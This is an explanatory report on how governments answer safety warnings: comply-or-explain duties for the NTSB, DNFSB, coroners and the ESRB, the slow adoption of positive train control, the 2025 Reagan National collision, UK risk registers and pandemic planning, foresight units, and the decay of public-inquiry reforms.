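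By this test, a siren on the Guadalupe could reasonably sound automatically when the river rises past a set height upstream. An order to evacuate 188,000 people below Oroville should be checked first, because a wrong order would be very expensive and a ten-minute check would usually leave most of the warning time. Even a false siren does more than disturb people's sleep, because some of them will ignore the next warning, as happened at Buffalo Creek.

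Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases missed floods. If each sensor gives a false reading on one night in 100, and the errors are independent, both do so on one night in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If each independently detects 95% of real floods, both detect only about 90%. The errors may not be independent, since one lightning strike can disable both sensors. FEMA recommends that unattended dams have alarms for lost power or communication, and that someone go to the dam when either fails and stay until it is restored.

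## Legal duties to answer a safety warning

After a plane crash, investigators may take a year to identify a danger that could kill again next week or not for a decade, and the agency that could remove it may see little reason to hurry. Some governments therefore impose a duty to respond, often called "comply or explain", which is a legal obligation to answer a warning or recommendation by a deadline, usually by complying or giving reasons for refusing. An independent body sends its recommendation to a named recipient, the recipient replies, and in most versions the public can read the reply. The recipient can't lawfully ignore the recommendation but still decides what to do about it.

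### Four versions of the duty

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can't make rules for any of these forms of transport, but section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each of its recommendations within 90 days. The secretary's department includes the FAA and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railways.

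The table compares this duty with three others. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent and unexplained deaths. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU created after the 2008 financial crisis, watches for dangers to the whole financial system.

| Who warns | Who must reply | Deadline | Permitted answers | If the recipient fails to reply or act |
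|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Adopt all, adopt part, or refuse, with reasons for any refusal | No penalty |
| DNFSB | Secretary of Energy | 45 days | Accept or reject, in whole or part | No penalty, but a rejection starts a second round |
| Coroners | Anyone who may have power to prevent more deaths | 56 days | Action taken, action planned with a timetable, or reasons for none | The Chief Coroner names those who don't reply |
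| ESRB | EU bodies, governments and financial supervisors | Set in each recommendation | Act, or justify not acting | The ESRB informs the European Parliament and the Council |

The nuclear board's procedure does the most to force a considered decision. *Board recommendations* (U.S. Code, 2023) requires the board to send the secretary a draft at least 30 days before the formal recommendation. The board must also consider whether its proposals are technically and economically feasible, according to the DNFSB. If the secretary rejects a recommendation, the board must reaffirm or revise it, and the secretary then has 30 days to reconsider (U.S. Code, 2016).

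The secretary can still reject a recommendation. In 2019 the department rejected one about protecting workers from fires and explosions at a tritium plant in South Carolina (Leone, 2019, *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*). In October 2021 it published the secretary's final decision, with reasons, on a 2020 recommendation about nuclear safety rules (Department of Energy, 2021).

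Coroners have a weaker tool because they can't recommend specific actions. They describe a concern, and the recipient decides what to do, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2026). This suits a coroner who knows how one patient died but not how to run a hospital. It also means nobody can check the reply against a proposed remedy.

The European board issues both warnings and recommendations, but recipients must "act or explain" only when they receive a recommendation. In November 2016 the board publicly warned Austria and seven other countries about their housing markets. It sent Austria a recommendation in December 2021, and Austria introduced binding limits on mortgage lending in August 2022. Austrian authorities had their own reasons for concern by then, so the recommendation may have made little difference. The board decides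 case by case whether to publish, because a public warning about weak banks could start the panic it is meant to prevent.

### Replies to coroners

Coroners issued 569 Prevention of Future Deaths reports in 2023 and 713 in 2024, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The number fell to 654 in 2025 (*Coroners statistics 2025 England and Wales*).

Estimates of how many recipients reply differ widely. TLT, another law firm, cites an online tracker that counted 25.2% of responses as overdue on 1 July 2025. The Chief Coroner found only 16 reports from 2024 with at least one response outstanding, about 2% of that year's total, according to Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026). The two figures are hard to compare. The Chief Coroner's published lists include only cases in which the coroner's office has confirmed that nothing arrived, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's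 *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026). A count based on published replies could also include replies that arrived late or that nobody posted.

The Chief Coroner hoped that naming organisations online would act as a "badge of dishonour". It may have helped, but two responses were still two years overdue when Clyde & Co checked. The effect is hard to measure without a comparable count from before the naming began.

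A reply doesn't show that anything has changed, because an organisation can write that it has retrained its staff and the coroner has no power to test the claim. Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* (2026) argues that reputational pressure is not enough without follow-up.

### Why "accepted" does not mean "carried out"

The NTSB follows up on its recommendations by grading each reply as acceptable or unacceptable and keeping the recommendation open until the recipient finishes the work or the board gives up. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists acceptance rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008.

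Rates this steady are probably cumulative, each covering all the recommendations up to that year. Recent changes barely affect a cumulative rate. If the NTSB had closed 10,000 recommendations, 82% of them acceptably, and then closed 200 more, half of them acceptably, the rate would fall only to 81.4%.

A yearly acceptance rate has a different problem, because it excludes recommendations that remain open. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, an acceptance rate of 90%. (NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* web page gives 67 and 9 for the same year.) The annual report shows how much the exclusion of open recommendations matters for three regulators.

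| Regulator | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| FRA (railways) | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| NHTSA (road vehicles) | 5 | 0 | 62 |

The railway regulator had a perfect acceptance rate for the year when only closed recommendations were counted, but it had also given unacceptable responses to 38 that remained open. A regulator that never finally refuses a recommendation can put it off for years without lowering its acceptance rate. Journalists who examined the regulator's record found that it had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

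The FAA's record looks better over a longer period, but it is still mixed. *Up in the Air*, the Arnolt Center's journalistic study of 25 years of recommendations to the agency, found that nearly a quarter had closed as unacceptable or superseded. Of the 187 still open, about a third had an unacceptable response.

The law leaves a gap between agreement and action. A secretary who accepts a recommendation under section 1135 promises to "carry out procedures to adopt" it, which may mean starting to draft a rule. The secretary must also attach a proposed timetable. In 1996 GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that the FAA had generally agreed with recommendations from the NTSB and other auditors over the previous few years, but had carried out only 64% of them by October 1995. GAO asked for target dates in the first reply, and the department agreed. The NTSB says closing a recommendation still usually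 takes several years.

The nuclear board has had the same problem. In November 2014 the Energy Department accepted the board's recommendation on emergency preparedness but said the work would take longer than the required year (Jacobson and Fletcher, *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer*, 2014). More than two years later the board's chairman was still asking for a long-overdue update (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB Wants Update on DOE Emergency Preparedness at Nuke Sites*, 2017).

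Even a completed recommendation may change little. After a ship's anchor struck an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB asked the pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to manage safety more systematically. The regulator published it in March 2025, but the bulletin did not require companies to act. Recommendations for a specific repair can achieve more. In 2022, part of a seaplane's tail controls came apart, and the plane crashed near Seattle, killing ten people. The manufacturer then changed its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace a small locking ring whenever they take that part apart. The NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2026.

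### Fifty years to automatic train control

On 20 August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The next year the NTSB recommended that the FRA study whether to require automatic train control, which stops a train if the driver misses a signal. The modern version, positive train control, compares a train's position and speed with its permitted route and speed, and brakes if the driver doesn't.

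The NTSB put positive train control on its "Most Wanted" list of priorities when the list began in 1990, and it was still there in 2008. Railways and the regulator ran trials during those years, but there was still no general requirement to install it. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train at Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while its driver was sending text messages. It hit a freight train, and 25 people died. President George W. Bush signed a law requiring positive train control 34 days later.

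The law set a deadline of 31 December 2015, which most railways were going to miss. They warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals rather than break the law, so Congress moved the deadline to 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020. In December 2017, three people died when an Amtrak train took a 30-mile-an-hour curve in Washington State at nearly 80. The system was not yet working on that line. Railways had the system running on all the required track, about 57,500 miles, in the last days of 2020.

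The slow adoption of positive train control is often cited as an example of deadly delay, with good reason, but part of the delay is defensible. The satellite navigation and digital radio that modern systems rely on did not exist in 1970. The system was also very expensive for the number of lives it could save. The NTSB counted about 300 deaths over five decades in accidents the system could have prevented, or roughly six a year. At that rate, if the system cost $10 billion over 20 years, which is near the low end of the regulator's estimate, each life saved would cost about $83 million. At the time, the Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at about $6 million. The regulator's 2010 analysis put the costs at about 20 times the safety benefits.

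That calculation leaves out the rare disaster that has not yet happened, such as a train releasing chlorine gas in a city, but it is still a serious reason to hesitate. The regulator could have published a refusal on those grounds, which Congress could then have overruled or accepted. Instead the question stayed open for decades, until Congress settled it in the month after a disaster.

### The collision near Washington

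On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac River that crossed below the approach to one runway. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter flying at the route's maximum height could pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

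The FAA already held data that could have served as a warning. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial planes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA also ran the programme through which airlines pooled their safety reports. According to testimony at the NTSB's hearing, a local group that included air traffic controllers had suggested marking danger spots on the helicopter charts, but the FAA didn't do it.

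Many of the 15,214 passes were probably uneventful, with each pilot watching the other aircraft. The 85 closest cases, about 26 a year, are better evidence of the risk. If one such case in 1,000 ended in a collision, the chance of a collision would be about 2.6% a year. Restricting the route would then be worthwhile if it cost less each year than 2.6% of the loss from a crash. It very likely cost less than that, because helicopters could usually wait or go another way.

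The duty to respond didn't help here because it begins only when the NTSB issues a recommendation, and it didn't require the FAA to examine or answer its own records. CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights* reports that the NTSB described years of unheeded warnings about helicopter traffic near the airport after completing its investigation. An Army investigation found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

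In March 2025 the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to keep helicopters off that part of Route 4 when planes were using the runway and find them another route. According to the NTSB, the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. These steps affected a few miles of airspace, cost little, and came within weeks after a disaster that was still in the news.

The final report followed in January 2026, with 50 recommendations. In July the NTSB's chairwoman wrote that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The FAA and the Army had, however, agreed to close a helicopter route, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026). The Air Current reported that the transportation department's inspector general had agreed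 to audit the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic branch. But the FAA said it would decide whether to reduce the number of hourly arrivals only after an analysis in 2027, and it told The Air Current that further updates on other points were not due until 31 May 2027.

According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), the NTSB had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, long before the crash, but the FAA had not adopted the recommendation. ADS-B In shows pilots the aircraft around them. The rules did not require it, though aircraft in busy airspace must normally carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. The Army helicopter was flying with its ADS-B Out switched off.

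The Senate and House passed competing bills. In November 2026 their negotiators agreed to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft (The Straits Times, *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026). They were still negotiating the requirements for military aircraft, although the crash had involved both a civilian and a military aircraft (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026).

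The FAA suspended Army helicopter training flights near Reagan National Airport in May 2025, after two airliners had to abandon landings because a Black Hawk came too close. In late 2026 the Army planned to resume the flights, though a National Academies report had just identified continuing risks in the area (AVweb, *Army Looks to Resume Helicopter Training Near Reagan National*). Lawmakers and the NTSB objected, and the Army postponed the flights. It had not yet formally asked for the FAA approval it still needed (AVweb, *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*).

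Delay therefore left planes flying without ADS-B In while officials argued about it, but it kept the helicopters away while they argued about the training flights.

### Should the warning body be able to give orders?

One argument for leaving the NTSB without authority to compel action is that this protects its independence. Congress separated it from the transportation department in the 1970s so that it could criticise regulators freely. If it wrote binding rules, it would have to defend them against lobbying and lawsuits, and it might soften its findings to avoid them. It would also have to investigate crashes that its own rules had helped to cause.

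A regulator also sees harms that an accident investigator may not. For years the NTSB wanted the FAA to require small children to have their own seats on planes instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The FAA refused in 2005 because some families would drive to avoid paying for another ticket, and driving is much more dangerous. If the NTSB had been able to order the change, flying might have become safer for infants, but more of them might have died on the roads.

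Critics answer that the present arrangement allows decades of delay. The ADS-B In recommendation, for example, was 16 years old when the two aircraft collided. Critics also argue that regulators, like other officials, may wait for more certainty than the public would want because they would be blamed for acting needlessly.

The train control and infant seat cases show that a regulator can have good reasons to resist a recommendation, which counts against letting investigators give binding orders. But those reasons justify refusing openly, not leaving a recommendation undecided for years, as the FAA and the other regulators do with many of those on the NTSB's list. A law could require a final decision by a set date and send any refusal to the legislature, while still letting the regulator weigh the costs. The nuclear board's second round is close to this, although it does nothing about a recipient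 who agrees and then takes years to act.

### What seems to raise compliance

Publication alone seems to be a weak remedy. The NTSB kept train control on its public list of priorities for 18 years before Congress required it, and some recipients of coroners' reports ignored the threat of being named. Publicity probably works better on an organisation that fears losing customers than on a government department with no customers.

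Deadlines help with replies more than with action. Most recipients of coroners' reports eventually answer, but they can meet a 56- or 90-day deadline by simply announcing a review. Recipients can also miss the deadline, as when the homeland security department left its auditors without an answer about screening passengers' shoes. Target dates for the work itself should be more useful because they show when a recipient has fallen behind, but GAO's finding from the 1990s includes no comparison to measure how much they speed up the work.

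Follow-up by legislatures has had the largest visible effect. Besides requiring train control, Congress ordered the Coast Guard in December 2025 to carry out, within a year, a November 2021 plan for safer ship anchorages near the damaged California pipeline. But legislators tend to act after deaths or a large spill, so these cases are weak evidence about recommendations that never made the news. Congress can also lose interest, as in 2024, when it repealed a requirement for yearly reports on the status of certain NTSB recommendations. *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, in the U.S. Code, contains an older version of that requirement. The 2024 law also required the NTSB to explain each recommendation made to the department that the board had closed as unacceptable. In Britain, the Chief Coroner's annual report goes to both Houses of Parliament (Davies-Jones,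 2025, *Publication of the Chief Coroner's Annual Report for 2024*), but receiving it does not oblige Parliament to question anyone about a missing reply.

All of this evidence comes from cases and simple counts. Cheap, specific recommendations are more likely to succeed under any system, and an investigator can get a high acceptance rate by asking for bulletins instead of new equipment. A fair comparison would match recommendations by cost and difficulty, then follow them for about ten years, counting those still open as well as those closed. An easier first test would be to compare how many replies to coroners met the 56-day deadline before and after the Chief Coroner began publishing names.

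## Horizon-scanning units and national risk registers

Coroners and accident investigators start from past deaths, while governments use horizon scanning and risk registers for harms that have yet to happen. Horizon scanning is the organised search for weak early signs of new risks. A risk register is an official list of risks scored by likelihood and impact, meant to guide planning. In principle, scanners find an unlisted danger, and officials then add it to the register, score it and assign it to a department that has to plan for it.

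Horizon scanners don't know what the danger will be, so they can't work from a list of indicators. Instead, they read scientific papers, patents and foreign news, group items that seem related, ask experts which ones could matter, and brief officials. The UK's Biothreats Radar, for example, brings together public reports of biological incidents around the world, according to a government implementation update (2025).

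Most of the signs that horizon-scanning units collect do not point to a real danger. Suppose a unit collects 1,000 signs a year, five of which do, and its experts forward four of those five to officials along with 5% of the rest. Officials then receive about 54 reports, four of which point to a real danger. At those odds, it is reasonable to spend a week studying each report, but not to build a stockpile in response to each one.

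### From a scenario to a score

The British government has published a risk register since 2008. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which the Cabinet Office produces with other departments.

Health minister Smyth (2025) stated in a written answer, *Department of Health and Social Care*, that every risk has a designated owner in the department responsible for the subject. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, a challenging but plausible version of the event. Without this rule, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to a method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

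The owner then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, on the scales given in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The likelihood estimate covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for deliberate attacks, because attackers' plans change faster. The impact score is based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. Panels of outside experts challenge the assessments, and the government plots most of the results on a public grid, leaving out some highly sensitive material.

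The 2026 register contains 95 risks, eight of which are linked versions of others. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill. The government treats slow-moving dangers separately as "chronic risks" and does not plot them on the grid. In 2025 it listed 26 of these, including climate change and artificial intelligence. The science and technology department also has an AI risk register, which includes scenarios where control of an AI system is lost, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

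The lead department plans for its risks, and England's 38 Local Resilience Forums adapt the national risk assessment to their areas. These forums are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies. In Cambridgeshire, for example, one priority is flooding on land below sea level. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local emergency bodies to assess risks and keep plans. It puts no such general duty on government departments, even though ministers control most of the money.

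### Influenza at the top of the list

From 2005 until Covid-19, officials ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the UK. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his briefing papers gave the chance of a pandemic as 3% a year and the deaths in the reasonable worst case as 750,000. If every pandemic were that severe, the average would be 22,500 deaths a year, about 13 times the number killed on British roads. Most pandemics are milder, but even a tenth of that average would have justified a large programme.

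The register had therefore ranked the danger about right. Heather Hallett, a retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, attributed much of the trouble to the scenarios. In *Module 1 report* (2024), she compared the deaths officials had assumed for the register's two disease scenarios.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
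| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19's death toll in the UK, more than 200,000, fell in the wide gap between the two scenarios. The health department had modelled the smaller one on SARS, a coronavirus that caused a limited international outbreak in 2002–2003. Its expert advisers had cautioned that they couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that.

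The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about the response. The 2019 version of the smaller scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because officials found their effect hard to predict. A planner reading both could conclude that only a small outbreak could be stopped. Most planning therefore concerned how to cope with the sick and the dead. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that the assessment had too little influence on decisions about prevention. He raised the issue twice more with officials in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound repetitive.

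Some of this criticism depends on hindsight. Experts across the West had advised that influenza was the greatest danger of this kind, and Hallett agrees that it still is. But MERS, a second deadly coronavirus, had appeared in 2012, and British officials had rehearsed an outbreak of it.

### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016 health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had handled a real outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. Nobody assigned the actions to anyone. The health department later said it had partly pursued some of them, but it never completed the briefing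 paper or the quarantine plan.

Exercise Cygnus that October was much larger. Over three days, more than 950 people acted out the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that might cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise report found that British plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It identified 22 lessons, many of them about hospitals and social care running out of capacity.

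A committee of ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, though that central finding does not appear in the record of the meeting. The ministers asked for work on different kinds of pandemic and on more radical ways to control transmission. They also set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but its work plan included neither request. The committee never met again. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018, but it held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

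Hancock knew about Cygnus and the board, and told the inquiry he found them reassuring because a structure existed to deal with the problem. A minister who knows only that a board exists can't tell whether it is doing anything.

Former ministers defended the diversion of staff by pointing out that it brought in about 15,000 extra people who could later work on Covid-19. Preparing for a no-deal exit also increased stocks of critical medicines. These were real benefits, but the board had missed its original deadline before the no-deal work peaked.

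Perfect follow-up to Cygnus would have given the UK better plans for crowded hospitals and care homes, but it would still have left a large gap, because the exercise began too late in its imaginary pandemic to test whether anyone could stop the disease early. The neglected actions from Alice were closer to what the country needed in January 2020. Local planners could not pursue them on their own, because the Local Government Association did not learn of Alice until 2022. The association had obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020.

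### What the government changed

Hallett wanted officials to assess several scenarios for each risk, consider prevention, and examine how one emergency can set off another. The UK government (2025) broadly agreed in its January reply. It had already added more generic disease scenarios in 2022 and an analysis of linked risks in 2023. A national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, was due to run from September to November 2025.

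The government refused two of the larger changes. Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office to replace lead departments in running the response to emergencies that affect the whole country. The government kept the lead departments, because they know their sectors, but made the Cabinet Office a joint leader. She also wanted an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness, which she called the most important of her ten recommendations, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. Ministers chose expert panels instead, which were to start work in April 2026. An outsider chairs each panel, and the government has promised to publish the panel's conclusions and what officials did about them, unless security prevents it.

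That promise resembles the duty to respond that accident investigators rely on, but ministers made it voluntarily and can withdraw it without changing the law.

### One scenario, two scores and a short window

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, defended using a single scenario. She told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her unit lacked the staff to develop several pandemic scenarios. Her objection about workload is fair, since three scenarios for each of 95 risks would mean 285 assessments. The government still considers one demanding scenario the right benchmark for capabilities that help in many emergencies, and says departments look at variations when they plan.

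This works for mortuary space, which any disaster with many deaths would require. It works less well where two versions of a risk call for different equipment. Influenza typically passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves contact tracers little time, whereas the early form of Covid-19 took about five. A second scenario is worth including when it would add to the list of things to buy or build. The UK Health Security Agency now does some of this in a separate register, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), whose method allows for several planning assumptions, including that countermeasures succeed.

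Scores can also hide a rare catastrophe. Many organisations multiply likelihood by impact to rank their risks. The example below uses the British likelihood bands and assumes that 100 deaths score 3 for impact.

| | Flood | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in five years | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 500,000 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Impact score | 3 | 5 |
| Scores multiplied | 12 | 5 |
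| Average deaths (chance × deaths) | 10 | 500 |

The flood gets more than twice the score, although the catastrophe would kill 50 times as many people on average. Part of the error comes from multiplying the scores. Each likelihood band starts at five times the level of the one below, so the scores work like logarithms, and one should add them. Adding gives 7 for the flood and 6 for the catastrophe. The order is still wrong because the impact scale stops at 5. If each further step meant five times as many deaths, 500,000 deaths would score about 8, giving the catastrophe a total of 9 against the flood's 7.

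The British government plots likelihood and impact scores on a grid and doesn't publish their product, which avoids the worst of this problem. It also names a national power cut among the most significant risks despite its low likelihood. But the impact scale still stops at 5, so the loss of drinking water gets the same impact score as a pandemic that infects half the country.

In 2014 and 2016 officials kept some risks off the grid by excluding anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. An event with a 1 in 25,000 chance of killing 33 million people, half the population, would have fallen below that threshold, although its expected toll is 1,320 deaths.

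The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2021, recommended that likelihood should not be the main basis for priorities, since it is often hard to estimate. Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act early in the outbreak because it thought too much about how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Officials have begun work with the Academy on a pilot that would compare the impact of a wider range of scenarios with the country's ability to respond. The 2026 register still uses the two scores. A government that dropped likelihood entirely would still need some way to choose between preparing for a pandemic and preparing for an asteroid strike, because it can't prepare for everything.

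A short time window makes long-lived protection look like a poor investment. If the chance of a pandemic is 3% a year, the chance of at least one is about 14% over five years and 46% over 20. Suppose a laboratory network costs 10 units of money, lasts 20 years and would avert a loss of 50 if a pandemic occurred. An official who counts only the next five years would reject it, because the expected saving of 7 is less than the cost. Over the network's full life, the expected saving is about 23. Before 2019 the government had a separate assessment that looked 20 years ahead, but it mostly left infectious diseases to the five-year one. The new analysis of chronic risks restores a longer view, but it lacks scores that officials could use to weigh those risks against the others when deciding what needs attention.

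A high score on the risk register does not automatically bring funding. The guide to the 2026 register suggests actions for businesses and charities but describes them only as examples. In 2017 Hammond reported that the health department had not committed enough resources to the work that followed Cygnus. In Northern Ireland, an official wrote in November 2019 that years of underinvestment had left the civil contingencies branch unfit for purpose. Hallett accepts that elected politicians must decide how to spend public money. Tying budgets to scores would also give departments, which assess their own risks, a motive to exaggerate them. A safer rule would require the lead department to publish what it would cost to close each known gap, and the minister to say which gaps the government has chosen to leave open.

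### Singapore's scanners

Singapore put more emphasis on scanning. It launched its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004, after a terrorist plot discovered in 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003 had surprised the government. The programme gave analysts in different ministries shared software to collect reports and look for patterns. The government added a separate Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009, which is now part of the Prime Minister's Office, so its staff have easy access to decision-makers.

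Singapore, which had built a specialist infectious-disease centre and introduced colour-coded alert levels after SARS, kept its Covid-19 death rate very low. But it's hard to credit horizon scanning with this, because countries learn more from an outbreak they have lived through than from a weak signal. South Korea and Taiwan also responded quickly after experience with coronaviruses. Singapore's government still failed to stop the disease from spreading through crowded dormitories for migrant workers, where nearly half of the roughly 320,000 residents had been infected by December 2020. The overcrowding was already known, so a better search for unknown dangers would not have helped much.

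### American foresight by statute and by choice

The United States has tried to extend the time horizon by law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022, requires the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years, and to repeat the assessment at least every ten years. A pandemic with a 3% chance of occurring each year has about a 60% chance of occurring within 30 years. The act also calls for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it, so it does more to link assessment to action than a list of risk scores does.

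RAND, a research organisation, published the first assessment in October 2024. It covered pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, and artificial intelligence. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. Ten years between assessments is too long for AI, though it may be reasonable for supervolcanoes.

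American intelligence agencies had practised foresight for much longer without such a law. From 1997 the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends*, a report on the next two decades or so, about every four years. The 2008 edition described how a new and highly transmissible respiratory disease might cause a pandemic before 2025, and mentioned China and its neighbours as a likely origin. The forecast was impressive, but the report presented it as one possibility among many and included no request for any particular official to act on it.

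In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition, but asked for a plan to rebuild it. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that wrote *Global Trends*. Her office said that a draft of the next edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. The draft remained unpublished, so outsiders could not check the accusation.

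Foresight units are easy to close because few people's daily work depends on them and the benefits of any one report may be decades away. The intelligence community's warning office, for example, was closed in 2011. Gabbard could end *Global Trends* with an announcement, but an administration could lawfully end the catastrophic-risk assessment only if Congress repealed the requirement for it. The administration could still produce the next assessment late or ignore its conclusions.

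## Inquiries after a disaster and the decay of their reforms

Foresight units struggle for attention because the harms they study have not happened yet. Attention is easy to get just after a disaster, and governments often set up a public inquiry to turn that attention into reform. Ministers create the inquiry but outsiders run it, and in Britain the chair is usually a serving or retired judge. By the time the inquiry reports, many of the people who promised to act on its findings may have left their posts.

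### From shock to reform

An inquiry starts with a mandate, which sets its questions and powers. It then gathers evidence and makes recommendations. The government decides which to accept, departments carry those out, and ideally somebody checks the results years later.

An inquiry's problems often start with its mandate, which ministers make broad to satisfy everyone who called for the inquiry. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a report for the British think tank the Institute for Government, gives the example of the Covid-19 Inquiry, whose mandate has 37 sub-clauses just to list what its factual account must cover.

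Gathering evidence can take years even when an inquiry has the power to compel witnesses. The inquiry into undercover policing, set up in 2015, took five years to hold its first public hearing, largely because it disagreed with the Metropolitan Police over what to disclose.

An inquiry may then make too many recommendations for anyone to follow. According to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries*, 54 British inquiries made 3,175 recommendations between 1990 and 2024, or about 59 each on average. With that many, a minister can leave out the hardest ones and still say that the government has accepted most of them.

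British ministers have no legal duty to accept an inquiry's recommendations or to explain why they reject them. The ministers who receive the recommendations may also not be the ones who asked for them. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, lasted seven years. During that time Britain had five prime ministers, and seven secretaries of state ran the department responsible.

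Follow-up is usually weakest of all, because an inquiry normally ends once it reports. Sir Brian Langstaff's unusually broad mandate, however, allowed him to keep his inquiry into infected blood open after its final report to monitor the government's response. Sir John Saunders, who investigated the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, publicly checked progress on his recommendations while his inquiry was still running. In a statement quoted in Weightmans' *Driving change from public inquiries*, he said that failings a coroner had identified after the London bombings of July 2005 had recurred in Manchester.

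A quick inquiry avoids some of these problems. After a school caretaker murdered two girls, the Bichard Inquiry of 2004 examined how the school had hired him despite earlier allegations against him. It took eight months and held 16 days of public hearings, and the government tightened criminal-record checks as a result. But its subject was much narrower than a pandemic.

### The British record

In 2017 the Institute for Government studied 68 inquiries held since 1990, which had cost £639 million and made more than 2,600 recommendations. Parliamentary select committees had given dedicated follow-up to only six of the 68, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*. (Its later count of recommendations covers more years but fewer inquiries, so the two must use different definitions.)

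One of the six was the inquiry into poor care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. The health department published an interim plan within a month and a detailed one nine months later, and the health committee held its own investigation. This combination is promising, but the poor care was a national scandal, so publicity may explain some of the effort.

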